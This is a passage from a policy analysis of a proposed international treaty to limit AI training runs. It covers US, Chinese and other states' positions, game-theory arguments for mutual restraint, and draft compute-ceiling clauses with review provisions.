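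The declaration's principles, as reported by The Straits Times, include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. States also promised to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". A state could sign the declaration and start a training run the next day, because these reported principles do not limit the size of a model.

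About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at each of the two earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This suggests that more detailed texts attract fewer signatures even when they aren't binding. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the drop from about 60 signatories to 35 can't be attributed to the wording alone. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

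The understanding between Trump and Xi in November also concerns the use of AI. Lawder and Chiacu report that, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, is broader and vaguer, and doesn't mention armed forces in this context. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints both versions.

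| Statement | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Xi, 24 September 2026, in Xinhua's account | AI technology |
| Xi, 19 November 2026, in Xinhua's account | AI, always |
| Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Major military operations |

Training a model is not a military operation, so State A's run would be consistent with Bessent's version. State B could argue that a model nobody can control would violate Xi's version, but nothing in that version would stop State A from training one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

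The agreements that followed Xi's visit to Washington in September were similarly limited. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They don't limit development and include no verification or enforcement.

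### What governments say about slowing down

The US government opposes international limits. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as VOA reports, and called the technology "almost completely good". Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The government is also tightening restrictions on the chips China can buy or rent.

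Trump's remarks after the November meeting were a little more open. According to 張 (2026), in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good, but when asked what the limits would be, he said the two had not discussed definitions. He also told Reuters that he liked the idea of a joint agreement to limit nuclear weapons but thought it would be very difficult to negotiate. A limit on AI training would hardly be easier to negotiate, since governments have decades of experience in counting warheads.

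American opinion on restricting AI is divided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block training runs, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply and small ones could not. This dispute is about domestic rules for companies, but a president who won't impose such rules is unlikely to accept a treaty that restricts his armed forces.

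China's leaders talk about preventing misuse and keeping humans in control. In September, Xi said the two countries should continue their AI dialogue and build on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's account of the Washington talks. Neither that account nor the one in November mentions slowing development. Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called AI a threat to China's political security but has also accused some countries of using their technological lead to stifle innovation elsewhere.

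*US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an opinion article in the state-owned Global Times, makes the second complaint at length. It says China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology, and warns that "arms control" could be a cover for limits that bind only one side. But it accepts the Cold War principle of reciprocal constraints, and proposes joint arrangements for reporting incidents and testing AI agents. The article doesn't commit the Chinese government, but it probably indicates which objections Chinese negotiators would raise.

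The United Kingdom has gone further than either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for the compact: AI that people can control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public and is kept from bad actors. None of these aims is a limit on training, and the list does not mention military models.

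### Whether both rivals could rationally hold back

On a pessimistic view, neither Trump nor Xi would accept any limit on training, so even the common ceiling would fail. Exame's columnist explains this with the prisoner's dilemma. All would be safer if everyone slowed down, but whoever slows down alone falls behind, so each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do. The column applies this mainly to companies, but Brekelmans sees governments in the same position.

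Martin and Kelly (2026) take the opposite view in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Which view is right depends heavily on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. In the invented example below, p is the chance that training ends in a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. The numbers are State A's results, and State B's are the mirror image.

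| | State B pauses | State B trains |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 6 | 2 × (1 − p) |
| State A trains | 10 × (1 − p) | 4 × (1 − p) |

If p is zero, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by training no matter what the other does, so both train and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if neither trained.

If p is above 40%, State A gets less than 6 from training while State B pauses, so State A prefers to pause as long as State B does. If State B trains, State A still does better by training too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think competition between countries over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, because countries gain more by cooperating, and a breakdown in communication could lead to dangerous mistakes. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs evidence that the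 other will hold back, so a secret military run does more damage than an announced one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also finds that the game the rivals are playing depends on the assumed risk. In its main model, where only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, pausing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does only if catastrophe is certain. The result changes if the loser's AI can cause one too. In the example above, if each state's training carried a separate risk p of catastrophe, both states would survive a race with probability (1 − p)^2. Once p exceeded 50%, State A would do better by pausing even if State B trained.

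In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less optimistic. In his first model, the United States and China each choose once and end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Repeated interaction, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

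Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore seems right for governments that take the risk of catastrophe very seriously. A president who calls AI almost completely good probably doesn't take it that seriously. A serious accident could quickly raise his estimate of the risk, and a treaty text that was ready by then would have a better chance of being signed.

### The United States

If the United States joined a training pause, it would probably ask for full exclusion or a notice-only exception. It took a similar position at the World Trade Organization, where it insisted that each state judges its own security needs. The common ceiling would require a change of US policy. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy calls for a "favorable balance of power" in the Asia-Pacific and offers China no reciprocal political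 limits. Under the common ceiling, American armed forces could not use the country's larger chip supply to train larger models.

The United States might also find compliance hard to prove. Its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. By RAND's reasoning, a state with so little domestic oversight can't easily reassure a rival, even if it wants to. Ratification would be difficult too. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and many would oppose a clause that let foreign judges rule on military training.

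The United States may have less to fear from a slowdown than its government assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. It concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead, since Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. That argument covers limits on computing and delayed releases, but not a complete pause lasting years. A rival outside such a pause would eventually catch up, so the United States would still need China's signature.

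### China

China might find the common ceiling the easiest real limit to accept. The same number would apply to China and the United States, which partly answers the complaint about one-sided arms control. American chip restrictions would also matter less, because China could obtain the few hundred H100-equivalents needed to use its full yearly allowance. Full exclusion would be worse for China, because the country with more chips could train larger military models.

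An equal ceiling would still leave the United States with the better models it already has. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also confirm the suspicion in the Global Times article. China might instead ask for an end to chip restrictions in return for signing.

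The council package would appeal to China only if China had a veto or enough friendly votes, and the United States would want the same. China would almost certainly reject the court package, since it has opted out of law of the sea proceedings on military activities and refused to take part in the South China Sea case.

### Other nuclear powers

The United Kingdom and France signed the principles in Spain, and Burnham's plan for independent checks on developers broadly resembles the council package. Neither country is likely to bind its armed forces while those of the United States and Russia remain unrestricted. If the two largest powers accepted a ceiling, the United Kingdom and France would probably accept it too and might press for review.

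Russia would probably favour exclusion. It has opposed outside investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and it argued at the World Trade Organization that a panel could not examine its security claims. In November 2026, Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and UN reform, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The reported topics did not include AI, although Trump and Xi discussed it during the same visit.

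The evidence on the other four is thinner. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. India has long objected to the treaty giving five recognised nuclear powers more rights than everyone else. The same ceiling for every army would avoid that objection, while a council with American and Chinese vetoes would revive it. Pakistan would probably wait for India, and North Korea would be unlikely to admit inspectors under any package.

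### States without frontier developers

Most states have no developer that could train a model above 10^24 FLOP, so they would give up little by signing even the court package. A tribunal would also let them challenge a powerful state without needing votes from that state's allies. Some would still refuse. Fifty of the countries at the summit in Spain did not sign principles that required almost nothing of them, and many governments avoid taking sides between their main trading partner and their main ally.

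These states would probably want something in return. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. A treaty that pauses AI training could similarly offer access to approved medical and scientific models, and help with repairing public networks. The offer would be cheap because a trained model costs little to copy, but the states that own the models would have to agree to share them.

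Other states' signatures would close off ways around the treaty, though they would not restrain States A and B. State A, for example, could not easily place its cluster in a friendly country that had signed. The Netherlands and South Korea matter more than their own training programmes suggest, because the most advanced AI chips are made with Dutch machines and contain South Korean memory. Both countries signed the principles in Spain.

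### Making review worth accepting

If the main rivals would sign a ceiling but not review, a drafter can offer a higher ceiling to states that accept review:

> 1. A State Party may use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to create a military model, counting all training of that model and of every model from which it derives. It need not state its purpose.
> 2. A State Party that has accepted review by the Council and the Tribunal may use up to 10^25 FLOP, subject to the rules on purposes, notice and end dates.

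Both limits would fall each year with the others. State A's narrower run comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the original training of the public model is counted, so both versions of its request exceed the lower limit. State A would have to accept review or use a smaller model, and inspectors would have to count its chips either way. Because the lower limit is above the civilian one, State B would have to tolerate some military training without knowing its purpose, but the largest exempt runs would all be open to challenge. It is uncertain whether the United States or China would sign even this, but a government could refuse review without refusing the whole treaty.
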